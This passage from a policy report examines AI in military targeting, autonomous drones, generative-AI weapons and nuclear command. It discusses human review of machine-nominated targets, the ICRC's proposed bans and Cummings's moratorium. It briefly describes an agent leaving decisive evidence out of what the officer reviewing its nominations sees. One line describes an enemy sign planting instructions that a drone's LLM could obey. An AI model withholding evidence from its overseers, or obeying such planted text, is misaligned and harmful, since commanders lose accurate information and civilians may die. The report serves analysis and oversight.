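A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces carried out the attack and that it was a war crime, according to the Reuters report in Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission found that the United States had failed to update the school's entry in its targeting databases or to confirm that the building was a military objective. It considered this worse than negligence because the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian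 building. The Reuters report does not mention AI.

The Pentagon had still not released its own findings in late November, and much of what is known about them comes from unnamed officials. In March, a US official and a person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that the initial military investigation appeared to show that American forces had hit the school. The newspaper reported that an intelligence error on the target list was probably the cause. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

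The outdated information was not hard to correct. The school had once been part of the naval base, but satellite images reviewed by NPR (2026) show that a wall had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. Air Force Times notes that the school also had its own website and was active on social media. But a current photograph alone might not have been enough. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared new satellite photographs with older ones.

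More serious allegations come from anonymous sources. In July, CNN's sources said that the databases contained warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" while rushing to provide targets (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). According to The Decoder, which draws on the LA Times, the military also missed a note identifying the building as a school.

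No published investigation has established that AI selected the school. In March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified it as a target, and the unpublished findings leave that question open. Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that, contrary to early accounts, a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive role in choosing the target. O'Connor, however, mentions reports that cite "over-reliance on AI" along with old intelligence and ignored warnings. It is plausible, but not established, that Maven made it quicker to turn an old database entry into a strike.

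Minab is a poor example of an agent hiding information from a commander. If CNN's sources are right, commanders there had a warning and went ahead anyway, which they could also have done with paper files. In Davidovic's hostage case, by contrast, the phone call never appeared on the screen.

### What volume does to review

Speed still matters because it can reduce the time reviewers have for each nomination. Suppose a headquarters receives 1,000 nominations a day and has ten reviewers, each working one 12-hour shift without a break. Together they have 7,200 minutes, or 7.2 minutes for each nomination. If an agent increases the number of nominations to 10,000 and nobody adds staff, each one gets 43 seconds. The headquarters would need 100 reviewers to get back to 7.2 minutes.

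The number of wrong nominations that reviewers approve depends on how many nominations arrive, how many of them are wrong and how many of the wrong ones the reviewers miss:

wrong approvals = nominations × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

In the table, the 10 per cent error rate is the one reported for Lavender. The other rates are invented.

| Nominations a day | Time for each | Error rate | Detection rate | Wrong approvals a day |
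|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.2 minutes | 10% | 80% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 minutes | 2% | 50% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 43 seconds | 10% | 80% | 200 |
| 10,000 | 43 seconds | 10% | 50% | 500 |
| 10,000 | 43 seconds | 2% | 50% | 100 |

If reviewers were as accurate in 43 seconds as in 7.2 minutes, ten times as many nominations would produce ten times as many wrong approvals. If the shorter time lowered the share of wrong nominations they caught from 80 to 50 per cent, wrong approvals would rise 25-fold, from 20 to 500.

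The machine's accuracy matters too. If a machine nominates 1,000 targets and 2 per cent are wrong, reviewers who catch no errors will approve 20 wrong targets. Careful reviewers could approve at least as many with a less accurate machine. Someone who wants human review only for safety might therefore spend the money on a better machine instead.

Reviewers also reject correct nominations. If they reject 10 per cent of the 900 correct ones in the first row, they lose 90 valid targets while catching 80 wrong ones, so most of their rejections are mistakes. A headquarters that only counted rejections might think its reviewers were doing very well.

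The cadets' 8.3 per cent counts only people who switched to a wrong answer, so it does not measure the share of all errors that reviewers miss. It leaves out cadets who started with the wrong answer, received the same wrong advice and kept their answer, although in a targeting cell those nominations would have gone through.

### What might improve checking

Training has the most encouraging evidence of any measure. West Point teaches its cadets about AI and about decisions in combat, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the cadets did better than the public, though they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. In their statistical model, however, neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice. The earlier survey suggests that a little knowledge can increase reliance on AI, so a short introductory course could conceivably make the problem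 worse. An army could find out whether training helps by training a randomly chosen half of its officers and then testing all of them.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Trusting a system more because it is said to be well tested is useful only if the claim is true, and in an army some of those claims will come from the company selling the system.

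Explaining a machine's recommendation can help or hinder the person checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that found the most effective designs make people think critically and verify the result for themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For the vehicle agent, a paragraph on why the truck is probably a launcher may be less useful than the original footage and the strongest evidence that it is something else. At Minab, a satellite photograph taken before the wall was built, shown beside a recent one, might have been enough.

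Neither aircraft experiment tested a forced delay, but the calculation above suggests that one would mainly limit volume. If every nomination had to receive at least five minutes of a reviewer's time, ten reviewers could handle no more than 1,440 a day. The rule would help only if reviewers had something to do with the time, such as comparing photographs or searching for the school's website. It would also have to bind commanders, since CNN's sources describe people who already had a warning and chose speed. The rule suits targets that do not move, such as buildings.

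Adding a second reviewer may catch few extra errors if the same staff have to do both reviews. Suppose 100 nominations are wrong and each reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors. If the second reviewer works independently, only 4 wrong nominations get past both. But if the same staff now review everything twice, they have half as much time for each review. If that reduced each reviewer's detection rate to 60 per cent, 16 wrong nominations would get through, compared with the 20 that a single reviewer with the full time would miss.

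The two reviewers may also make the same mistakes. Suppose 10 of the 100 errors come from an outdated database that both reviewers use, so neither can detect them. Each reviewer working alone would still catch 80 of the 100 errors, all from the other 90. About 11 errors then survive both reviews instead of 4, and 10 of those come from the database. A second officer at Minab who saw the same old entry and the same recent photograph would probably have approved the same strike.

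A second check should therefore use different information. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to automatically compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person. This check could well have flagged a school with its own website. It would be less useful for detecting a family sheltering in a warehouse, because no map would show them.

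Militaries can also check after the attack. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". Without such checks, a force cannot know its error rate or its detection rate, so it can only do the calculation above with assumed figures.

The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept (2026), and officials said the remaining staff could not investigate Minab. Cohen's sources said commanders had not ordered the last stage of the standard damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official replied that the Pentagon intended its independent investigation to replace that stage. But only a handful of officers could see what the investigators had learned from interviews,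 while American forces kept striking Iran.

### Impossible, or only done badly?

Most of this evidence concerns checks that people did badly or that commanders gave them little chance to do well. Cadets who had ten seconds or less and could see the aircraft seldom changed their answers to match wrong advice. The wall at Minab was visible from space for about a decade. If Abraham's sources are right, the Israeli army could have required its officers to look at the intelligence behind each name but chose not to. This evidence doesn't show that competent staff with enough time could not have checked the recommendations well.

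Review becomes impossible when the reviewer has nothing to check the recommendation against. In the hardest rounds of the aircraft experiment, the picture completely hid one of the three features that participants needed. Because they could not verify the advice, Kahn and colleagues left those rounds out of their analysis of automation bias. An officer who sees only what an LLM-based agent has selected may be in the same position with every nomination, and neither training nor a longer shift would change that. Davidovic's argument is about this situation, which neither the experiments nor the reporting on Gaza and Iran tests.

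A military that wants to use an agent to nominate targets should have to show that its officers can catch the agent's errors. It could plant known errors among the nominations, including some where the agent leaves out the decisive evidence, and measure how many the officers catch at the pace war would require. If they catch most of them only when they have the original footage and fewer cases to review, the rules should require both.

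## Weapons that select and attack people, and weapons run by language models

An officer who reviews the targets a machine nominates can reject one, but nobody reviews the individual target once an autonomous weapon is in flight, so people have to exercise their judgment before they activate it. The ICRC thinks they cannot do this properly with autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects, or with those that attack people. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, instead proposes a moratorium on letting generative AI, which includes LLMs, control any weapon.

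### What the ICRC would prohibit

The ICRC has been calling for binding rules since 2021. Its official Laurent Gisel said in August that it wants to ban only two categories of autonomous weapons, which it considers "the most unacceptable" (Al-Monitor, 2026).

The ban on unpredictable weapons would apply when users cannot understand, predict and explain how a weapon works and what it will do. The ICRC compares using such a weapon to "blind firing". Attackers have to direct each attack at a specific military objective, and a commander who cannot tell what will trigger a weapon is not doing so. The GGE's text already prohibits uses whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, but the ICRC would also ban weapons that are unpredictable by design.

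It is less clear which weapons those are. The ICRC says that weapons that use machine learning, and certain swarms, are likely to have unpredictable effects. But its best argument concerns weapons whose functioning changes after activation, and not all machine-learning models change after activation. Engineers can train a vision model, freeze it, test it on thousands of images and install the same model on every drone. They can learn much less from testing drones that react to one another, or an LLM-based agent that keeps its memory. The ICRC asks for "a reasonable degree of certainty" but gives no figure, so a government could argue that almost any weapon it has tested is predictable enough.

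The ICRC's proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons does not depend on whether they are predictable. It would cover a drone that attacks everyone it finds in a field, even if its behavior is perfectly predictable.

### How a target profile works

A target profile is the general description that an autonomous weapon compares with its sensor readings. It can be as simple as a certain weight on a landmine's pressure plate. For a drone with a trained vision model, it is whatever patterns the model learned from labelled pictures.

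Suppose the model gives every person in view a score between 0 and 1 for "enemy soldier", and the drone attacks anyone who scores 0.85 or above. A man in a helmet and camouflage scores 0.93. He then drops his rifle and raises his hands, which makes it illegal to attack him. His clothes have not changed, so he may still score 0.93.

Engineers could add a second model to detect surrender, but they would have to decide what surrender looks like. Governments disagree even about the white flag. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium treat it as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. The ICRC also says that a soldier who is putting down a weapon and raising his hands can look much like one who is about to shoulder it and fire. If a drone spared everyone with raised hands, enemy soldiers could advance with their hands up. The law forbids this, but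 the drone would still need a way to deal with it.

Injury is no easier to recognise. A badly wounded soldier may gesture incoherently from pain, lie still as a sniper would, or crawl towards the enemy for help and be mistaken for an attacker.

Whether a civilian is protected from attack can depend on his motive. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he means to sell them for his own profit, but if he is stealing them to help the enemy, he is taking a direct part in hostilities and is a lawful target while he does so. The two thefts could look identical on video. Additional Protocol I presumes that a person is a civilian when there is doubt, so somebody would also have to decide which scores count as doubt.

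Using many drones makes these errors more dangerous. The ICRC warns that swarms could break the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Suppose each drone spares a wounded soldier 90 per cent of the time and five drones pass over him in turn. If their errors are independent, his chance of surviving all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. Drones with the same software would tend to make the same errors, which would bring his chance closer to 90 per cent. But they would also keep failing to recognise the same kinds of casualty.

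None of this proves that software can never recognise a surrender. The ICRC says it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" without a significant risk of violations. This is an informed judgment about how varied human behaviour is in war, but the ICRC offers no test results to support it.

### The wording proposed in August 2026

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two additions to the GGE's draft report. One, paragraph 35 *bis*, would prohibit developing and using lethal autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile represents people in some other way. Because the prohibition applies to weapons "designed or used" this way, it would include a general-purpose drone that a soldier sets to select and attack people.

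The language about presence, proximity and contact comes from the law on landmines, which the ICRC regards as rudimentary autonomous weapons. In 1996 states tried to make mines safer with rules on fencing, monitoring and how long a mine stays active. Most of them decided these rules were not enough and banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, but left anti-vehicle mines legal.

Paragraph 36(b) *bis* would restrict lethal autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", which are objects that are military regardless of their current use, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, like a hotel where troops are staying or a bridge that the enemy is about to cross.

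The ICRC explains the difference with the example of a civilian bus that soldiers use briefly. A commander might activate a weapon to find and destroy that type of bus while it is carrying troops. If the soldiers have left and the bus is carrying civilians again by the time the weapon finds it, the weapon would work as designed and still hit a civilian object. The ICRC says this risk is "significantly lower" with a tank.

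The second proposal sought to restore a restriction that was in the December 2025 text but that negotiators had removed from the July 2026 draft. The anti-personnel ban also had supporters before August. Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament meetings, reported that some participants had asked for one in talks early in the year. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign for a treaty, complained that states had not addressed the issue.

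The ICRC also gives reasons from outside the battlefield. Police, armed groups and criminals might acquire these weapons, and human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary. Even so, the ICRC considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The ICRC (2026) said it regretted that the CCW's Review Conference ended in November without a clear mandate for those negotiations. In December, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) again called for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

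### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

The ICRC wrote in 2025 that armies were using autonomous weapons against objects, not people, and that a ban would work best if states agreed on it before anyone developed anti-personnel versions. If a report from Ukraine is right, someone had already developed them by then.

In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a 2024 test in which ten quadcopters flew to the front near Chasiv Yar in "Terminator Mode". Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that the drones had no video feed or other link to an operator and that his company has not repeated the trial.

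The evidence for the deaths is thin. Piloted drones later found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers in the area, and the team concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them, according to AI Directory, a minor outlet that summarised the interview. Nobody watched the attacks, and something else could have killed the soldiers in such a heavily contested area. Kokhanovskyy also makes drones for a living, so he has a reason to advertise what they can do. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated the report as unconfirmed in August.

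There is better evidence for a Russian drone attack on a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation based on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. The drone was one of about six flying together. They had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contacting an operator, and they transmitted no radio signals. The computer in the drone that struck was unencrypted, so the experts could examine its code and the terrain images that kept it on course. They said the code showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise.

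The missing antennas prove that nobody was steering the drone, but not that it chose its own target, since a drone can also fly to fixed coordinates without a radio link. The code is much stronger evidence that it chose its own target. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the computers inside, but the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians.

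According to The Insider, operators sent the drone to a specific petrol station, where it was to find its final target by itself. Its makers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching its target.

| Attack | What people decided | What the machines decided |
|---|---|---|
| Near Bakhmut, 2024, as the drone maker describes it | To attack whatever was in one area, and when to launch | Which people or objects in the area to hit |
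| Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026, as Ukrainian investigators describe it | To attack a particular petrol station, and what type of object the drone should look for | How to fly the last stretch and which object to aim at |

No person chose who died in either case. The drone at Zaporizhzhia apparently did not choose them either, because it was searching for propane tanks and hit something on the way. The ICRC's proposed ban on attacking people would therefore probably not have covered it. The restriction to military objectives by nature would have covered it, because a petrol station is at most a military objective by use. A person also made the most questionable decision, which was to attack a petrol station in a city. But a pilot with a working video link might have seen the building, or the people sheltering near it, and turned away.

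The legal scholar Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, asks who intended those three deaths, since the operators selected "a target category, not a victim". He argues that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it. This difficulty is serious at Zaporizhzhia but less so near Bakhmut, because someone who launches drones expecting everyone in the area to die has intended those deaths.

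Meduza reports that Russia, according to Ukraine, has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and that Ukraine is testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Until now, however, large-scale use of machine vision has been limited to the last seconds of an attack, after an operator has picked the target. Some other reports of autonomy concern the timing of a strike. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* describes three drones that flew towards a Russian position in 2025 and decided among themselves when to strike.

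### Objections to a ban on attacking people

Armed forces might confine autonomous anti-personnel weapons to places without civilians, such as no man's land that residents left months ago. This would remove much of the difficulty of telling civilians from soldiers, and the ICRC wants to restrict the autonomous weapons it would not ban to such places. But the weapons could still attack soldiers who are surrendering or wounded, and the medics who come to collect them. The restriction would also depend entirely on the user following it, because the same drone could attack people in a town.

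The history of landmines suggests that armies may not follow rules on careful use, though the comparison is imperfect because a mine can kill a farmer decades after a war, while a small drone runs out of power the same day. An autonomous drone that searches one trench for 40 seconds, after a pilot has seen soldiers firing from it, is not obviously worse than an artillery shell. The ICRC's ban would still prohibit it. That is a real drawback, and the best reason for accepting it is that inspectors could hardly check which trench a drone searched or for how long.

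Human soldiers also kill people who are surrendering, out of fear, anger or confusion, so a ban cannot rest on the idea that people always get this right. Machines might reduce such killings, as defenders of autonomous weapons argue more generally. To support that claim here, a military would have to show the same footage of surrendering, wounded and fighting soldiers to its drones and its pilots, and publish how often each would have attacked. No such comparison supports the Bakhmut test. The maker said the drones there would kill everything they saw, which suggests that they did not check for surrender.

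Soldiers and machines also differ in what happens after they attack someone they shouldn't. A court can try a soldier who shoots a prisoner, and his comrades may stop him from doing it again. A fault in a target profile stays in every copy of the weapon until somebody finds and fixes it, which may not happen if the drones send back no video.

The objection about vehicles is harder to answer. Under the ICRC's proposals, an autonomous drone could not attack one soldier on foot but could attack an armoured personnel carrier with ten soldiers inside. If it is wrong for a machine to choose which people to kill, the armour should make no difference. Those who oppose these weapons on grounds of human dignity therefore have reason to want a wider ban, or need to explain why they accept anti-vehicle mines.

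The ICRC's legal argument still holds despite this objection because it concerns the risk of hitting a protected person or object by mistake. A personnel carrier is easier to recognise than a person's intentions, and it remains a military objective even if some of the soldiers inside are ill or asleep. The ICRC's proposal makes sense as a rule about distinction, but it does not fully express the principle that machines should not decide who dies.

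Limiting targets to military objectives by nature excludes the pickups and motorcycles that soldiers often use, which look the same as civilian ones. But it may still let a developer train a drone to look for rifles and claim that it attacks only objects, because the ICRC counts enemy weapons among military objectives by nature. In practice the drone would attack whoever was holding the rifle. The phrase about profiles that otherwise represent people probably covers this, but a treaty should say so explicitly.

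### Cummings's case against generative AI in weapons

Nothing in the reports from Ukraine suggests that an LLM chose a target. The drone at Zaporizhzhia apparently used a small model trained to recognise particular objects. *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (Cummings, 2025), a position paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, is about a different technology, generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. Generative AI cannot operate a weapon on its own, so Cummings expects it to enter weapons as part of an agentic system.

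The proposed moratorium would bar using generative AI to "control, direct, guide or govern any weapon", whether the model runs on the weapon or elsewhere. It would cover both an LLM that steers one drone and an LLM-based agent that assigns targets to fifty. Cummings also says that the technology has no place in targeting and is not ready for weapons even as an assistive tool, which would seem to rule out an agent that nominates targets for an officer to approve. The moratorium does not exempt defensive weapons, and one of the developments she finds worrying is a partnership between Anduril and OpenAI to detect and respond to aerial threats.

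Her main concern is hallucination, when a model makes up all or part of an answer. She cites estimates that GPT-4 did so in 28.6 per cent of cases in scientific writing and 58 per cent in legal analysis, and figures from OpenAI of 33 to 79 per cent for later models. In one study, a model given documents to consult still hallucinated in 27.6 per cent of cases when summarising news.

She also argues that these models reason badly. In studies she cites, GPT-4 produced a successful plan in roughly 12 per cent of attempts and a successful route in 10.3 per cent. Drawing the map as a grid raised the success rate for routes only to 14.7 per cent.

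Cummings thinks this matters most when no rule fits the situation. During the 1991 Gulf War, American forces bombed an Iraqi factory that had a sign in English identifying it as a baby milk plant. The United States said the sign was a ruse and the factory made biological weapons. People still dispute this account. To judge the target properly, somebody had to consider what the factory had made before, whether workers could have converted it, and why the sign was in English. Cummings calls this expert reasoning and says no current AI can do it reliably.

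Because there are no public data on generative AI in weapons, she uses evidence from self-driving cars. In 2023 a car operated by Cruise drove into the back of an articulated bus. Its sensors had detected the bus, but its software effectively filtered out the rear section. Braking for objects that are not there has caused about twice as many self-driving car crashes as failing to recognize real ones. She does not think human supervision would solve the problem in weapons, because a lot of false information under time pressure overloads operators and makes automation bias more likely.

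### How her premises hold up in late 2026

The claim that these models cannot plan or do mathematics is out of date. The evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that public models complete half of its new, harder test tasks, even those that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In the same month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from 1859. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified the result. Arguments for a ban should therefore not depend on GPT-4's 12 per cent.

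The hallucination figures are also old, and several come from tasks in which a model had to recall facts or references from memory. Those percentages do not measure how often an agent makes mistakes when it checks a radar log.

Cummings's concern about reliability is much better supported. *Humanity's First Exam*, which Google researchers published in November 2026, consists of questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question. Most of the errors involved visual perception, a serious weakness in a system that has to interpret drone video. Controlling a body is also difficult. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis had language models operate a simulated humanoid robot, the best one succeeded in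 61 of 100 attempts.

The comparison with cars now supports both sides. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, by the company's own analysis of more than 270 million miles. That month California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure. A system can be much safer than people on average and still fail in situations a person would find easy. In war, an enemy would create such situations on purpose. For example, an LLM may mistake text it sees for an instruction, so an enemy could put a sign on a factory roof with instructions for the drone.

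One of Cummings's technical premises is that neural networks give different outputs every time, even with the same input. This was wrong even when she wrote it, because a trained network is normally a fixed calculation. LLM outputs vary mainly because developers have the models choose each word partly at random, and developers can remove most of that variation. But repeatable outputs can still be hard to predict. If a slightly different camera angle changes the answer from "tractor" to "launcher", getting the same mistake every time from that angle doesn't help the commander.

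Her conditions for ending the moratorium therefore make more sense than much of her evidence. She wants researchers to be able to model and predict hallucinations, and developers to have access to physical test ranges where they can expose systems to difficult conditions. She repeated the call for test ranges in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, which warns against relying only on simulation. Requiring researchers to predict every error is too strict, since nobody can do that for a human pilot. A fairer condition would be a known error rate for a particular task, in stated weather and terrain, against an opponent who is trying to cause errors.

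A ban on generative AI would also fail to cover other systems with the same faults. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and Its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, 2025) proposes defining AI-powered autonomous weapons by their behaviour. That definition would fit the evidence better, because the drones that have reportedly killed people in Ukraine would fall outside Cummings's moratorium if they contained no generative model.

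The table compares how the proposals would treat five systems. "Depends" means the answer depends on how well people can predict the weapon's effects.

| System | ICRC ban on attacking people | ICRC ban on unpredictable weapons | Cummings's moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with a trained vision model that hunts soldiers | Covers it | Depends | Does not cover it |
| Drone with a trained vision model that hunts tanks | Does not cover it | Depends | Does not cover it |
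| LLM-based agent that sends drones to attack tanks without approval | Does not cover it | Probably covers it | Covers it |
| Rule-based missile defence on a ship | Does not cover it | Does not cover it if well tested | Does not cover it |
| LLM-based agent that nominates people for an officer to approve | Does not cover it | Does not cover it | Probably covers it |

The agent in the last row may have more influence over who dies than any of the others, but neither of the ICRC's bans would apply to it, because a person formally selects each target. Cummings's moratorium probably would apply. Her argument is weakest here, though, because an officer with the original footage and an hour to spare may well catch an LLM's mistake, while nobody has time to check for one during a drone's final dive.

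## Nuclear forces and offensive cyber operations

In a nuclear crisis, the most important decision usually belongs to one person, a president or prime minister, who may have only minutes to make it. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and officers need part of that time to detect it, confirm it and reach the leader. In an offensive cyber operation, by contrast, an agent may take thousands of small steps through other people's computers, and hardly any would look important enough to bring to a leader.

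### Four steps towards a launch

According to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, nuclear forces depend on command, control and communications systems, whose functions include situational awareness, planning, decision-making and carrying out orders. For a leader deciding whether to retaliate, these systems' work divides into warning, advice, planning and launch.

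Warning means working out whether an attack is under way. In September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles had been launched. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alert.

Armed forces reduce this danger by seeking confirmation from a different kind of sensor, such as radar. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a real attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000. The satellites detect 99 per cent of attacks and raise a false alarm on one day in 10,000. The radars also detect 99 per cent, and show missiles that are not there on one occasion in 1,000. If both report an attack, the odds that it is real are:

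odds = 1/100,000 × 0.99/0.0001 × 0.99/0.001 ≈ 98 to 1

After the satellite alarm alone, the chance of an attack is only about 9 per cent, because false alarms are so much more common than attacks. Radar confirmation raises the chance to 99 per cent, provided the radars' errors are independent of the satellites'.

An LLM-based agent that combines both feeds could destroy that independence. If it interprets an ambiguous radar track as a missile because the satellites have just reported one, the leader sees two confirmations but has little more evidence than one would provide. The decision to retaliate depends above all on whether the attack is real, so a leader who has only the agent's answer to that question has very little left to judge. RSIS adds that developers have little data for training or testing such systems. They have no recording of a real nuclear missile attack. AI might still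 reduce false alarms without replacing the separate reports, for example by learning to recognize sunlight on clouds.

An agent that advises the leader could draft the assessment of the enemy's intentions and rank the responses, but it might leave out the option of waiting or of calling the other capital. Human advisers leave things out too, but a leader can turn to another adviser who disagrees. An agent's advice therefore leaves more room for judgment than a fused warning does, as long as the leader also hears from people and has time to listen. Speakers at a December forum warned that AI could leave leaders less time to defuse a crisis (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). Faster analysis could instead give a leader longer to think, if the armed forces do not use the time saved to act sooner.

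Officers do most nuclear planning in peacetime, so they could spend months checking an agent's work. The risk is greater if the agent revises plans during a crisis. A leader might then choose an option they remember from an exercise without knowing that the agent had changed the targets an hour earlier.

An agent with the power to order a nuclear launch would leave the leader nothing to decide. Having officers turn the keys would not restore human judgment if their only job was to obey the agent.

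A serious argument for automatic retaliation is that it gives leaders less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, because they know retaliation will follow even if a first strike kills the whole government. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this purpose, though by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to authorise the launch. States can get much the same reassurance while leaving the decision with people, either by using submarines that are hard to find or by authorising surviving commanders in advance to retaliate.

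### What governments have promised

A 2024 White House framework forbids US agencies to use AI to remove a human "in the loop" for "actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons (quoted in DiNapoli, 2026, *The End of the Loop*). The word "informing" extends the rule beyond the launch itself to warning and advice. But DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, objects that requiring a human in the loop sets no minimum for what that person has to contribute. A watch officer who forwards an agent's assessment without reading it is arguably still in the loop.

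In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress also declared that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. That principle applies after the president has decided, so it gives little protection against a misleading warning.

There is also pressure to automate more. In 2020 the general in charge of NORAD, the command that warns the United States and Canada of missile attack, told senators that some systems had to move from a human "in the loop" to a human "on the loop", according to DiNapoli. People would supervise a largely automatic process and make only the key decisions. He was not speaking specifically about nuclear launch.

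The broadest text is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

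The resolution's preamble quotes two earlier promises. On 16 November 2024, China and the United States affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and Britain, in language close to the American wording, promised human control and involvement in actions critical to "informing and executing" their decisions.

The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain has proposed a binding instrument that would cover the decision to authorise nuclear use. According to HCSS, the commission's report also includes a much broader red line against integrating AI into nuclear decision-making. Read literally, that red line could prohibit a program that only filters noise from a radar signal used for warning.

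| Commitment or proposal | What people must control | What it leaves open | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework, 2024 | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision | How much the human has to contribute | Executive policy |
| US defence act for 2025 | Carrying out the president's decision | Most of warning and advice | Statement of policy in a statute |
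| China and the United States, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning, advice and planning | Political statement |
| France and Britain | Actions critical to informing and executing the decision | How much the human has to contribute | Political statement |
| General Assembly resolution, 2025 | The whole command, control and communications system | What control and oversight mean | Not binding |
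| Global Commission's proposed instrument | The decision to authorise use | Warning, advice and planning | Binding on states that joined |

### Who voted against the resolution

The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists six nuclear-armed states among the nine opponents: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted against. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

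In its *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, repeated the three governments' commitment to human control but said that the text did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. This objection has some basis, because the preamble mentions AI's possible uses in disarmament but not in improving warning. Australia made a similar criticism but still voted in favour.

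Russia called the initiative premature and wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the subject mainly among themselves. Its delegate said that states share no definition of AI or of human control, according to UN Transcripts' automatic, unofficial record, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Israel and North Korea explained their positions on other resolutions at that meeting but gave no reason for opposing this one.

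Russia's point about definitions is fair. Switzerland supported the resolution but said that it did not account for the specific features of human control over nuclear weapons, according to another automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Egypt also voted in favour, but regretted that the text had become much less ambitious and that the nuclear powers still did not support it.

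The votes probably had as much to do with who makes the rules as with AI. RSIS suggests that the nuclear powers did not want even a non-binding text to create expectations about their conduct. The American position on a separate resolution about military AI in general supports this reading. The United States voted for a similar text in 2024 but opposed the 2025 resolution, warning of "centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

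The divide remained a year later. At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) reported that the nuclear powers did not attend.

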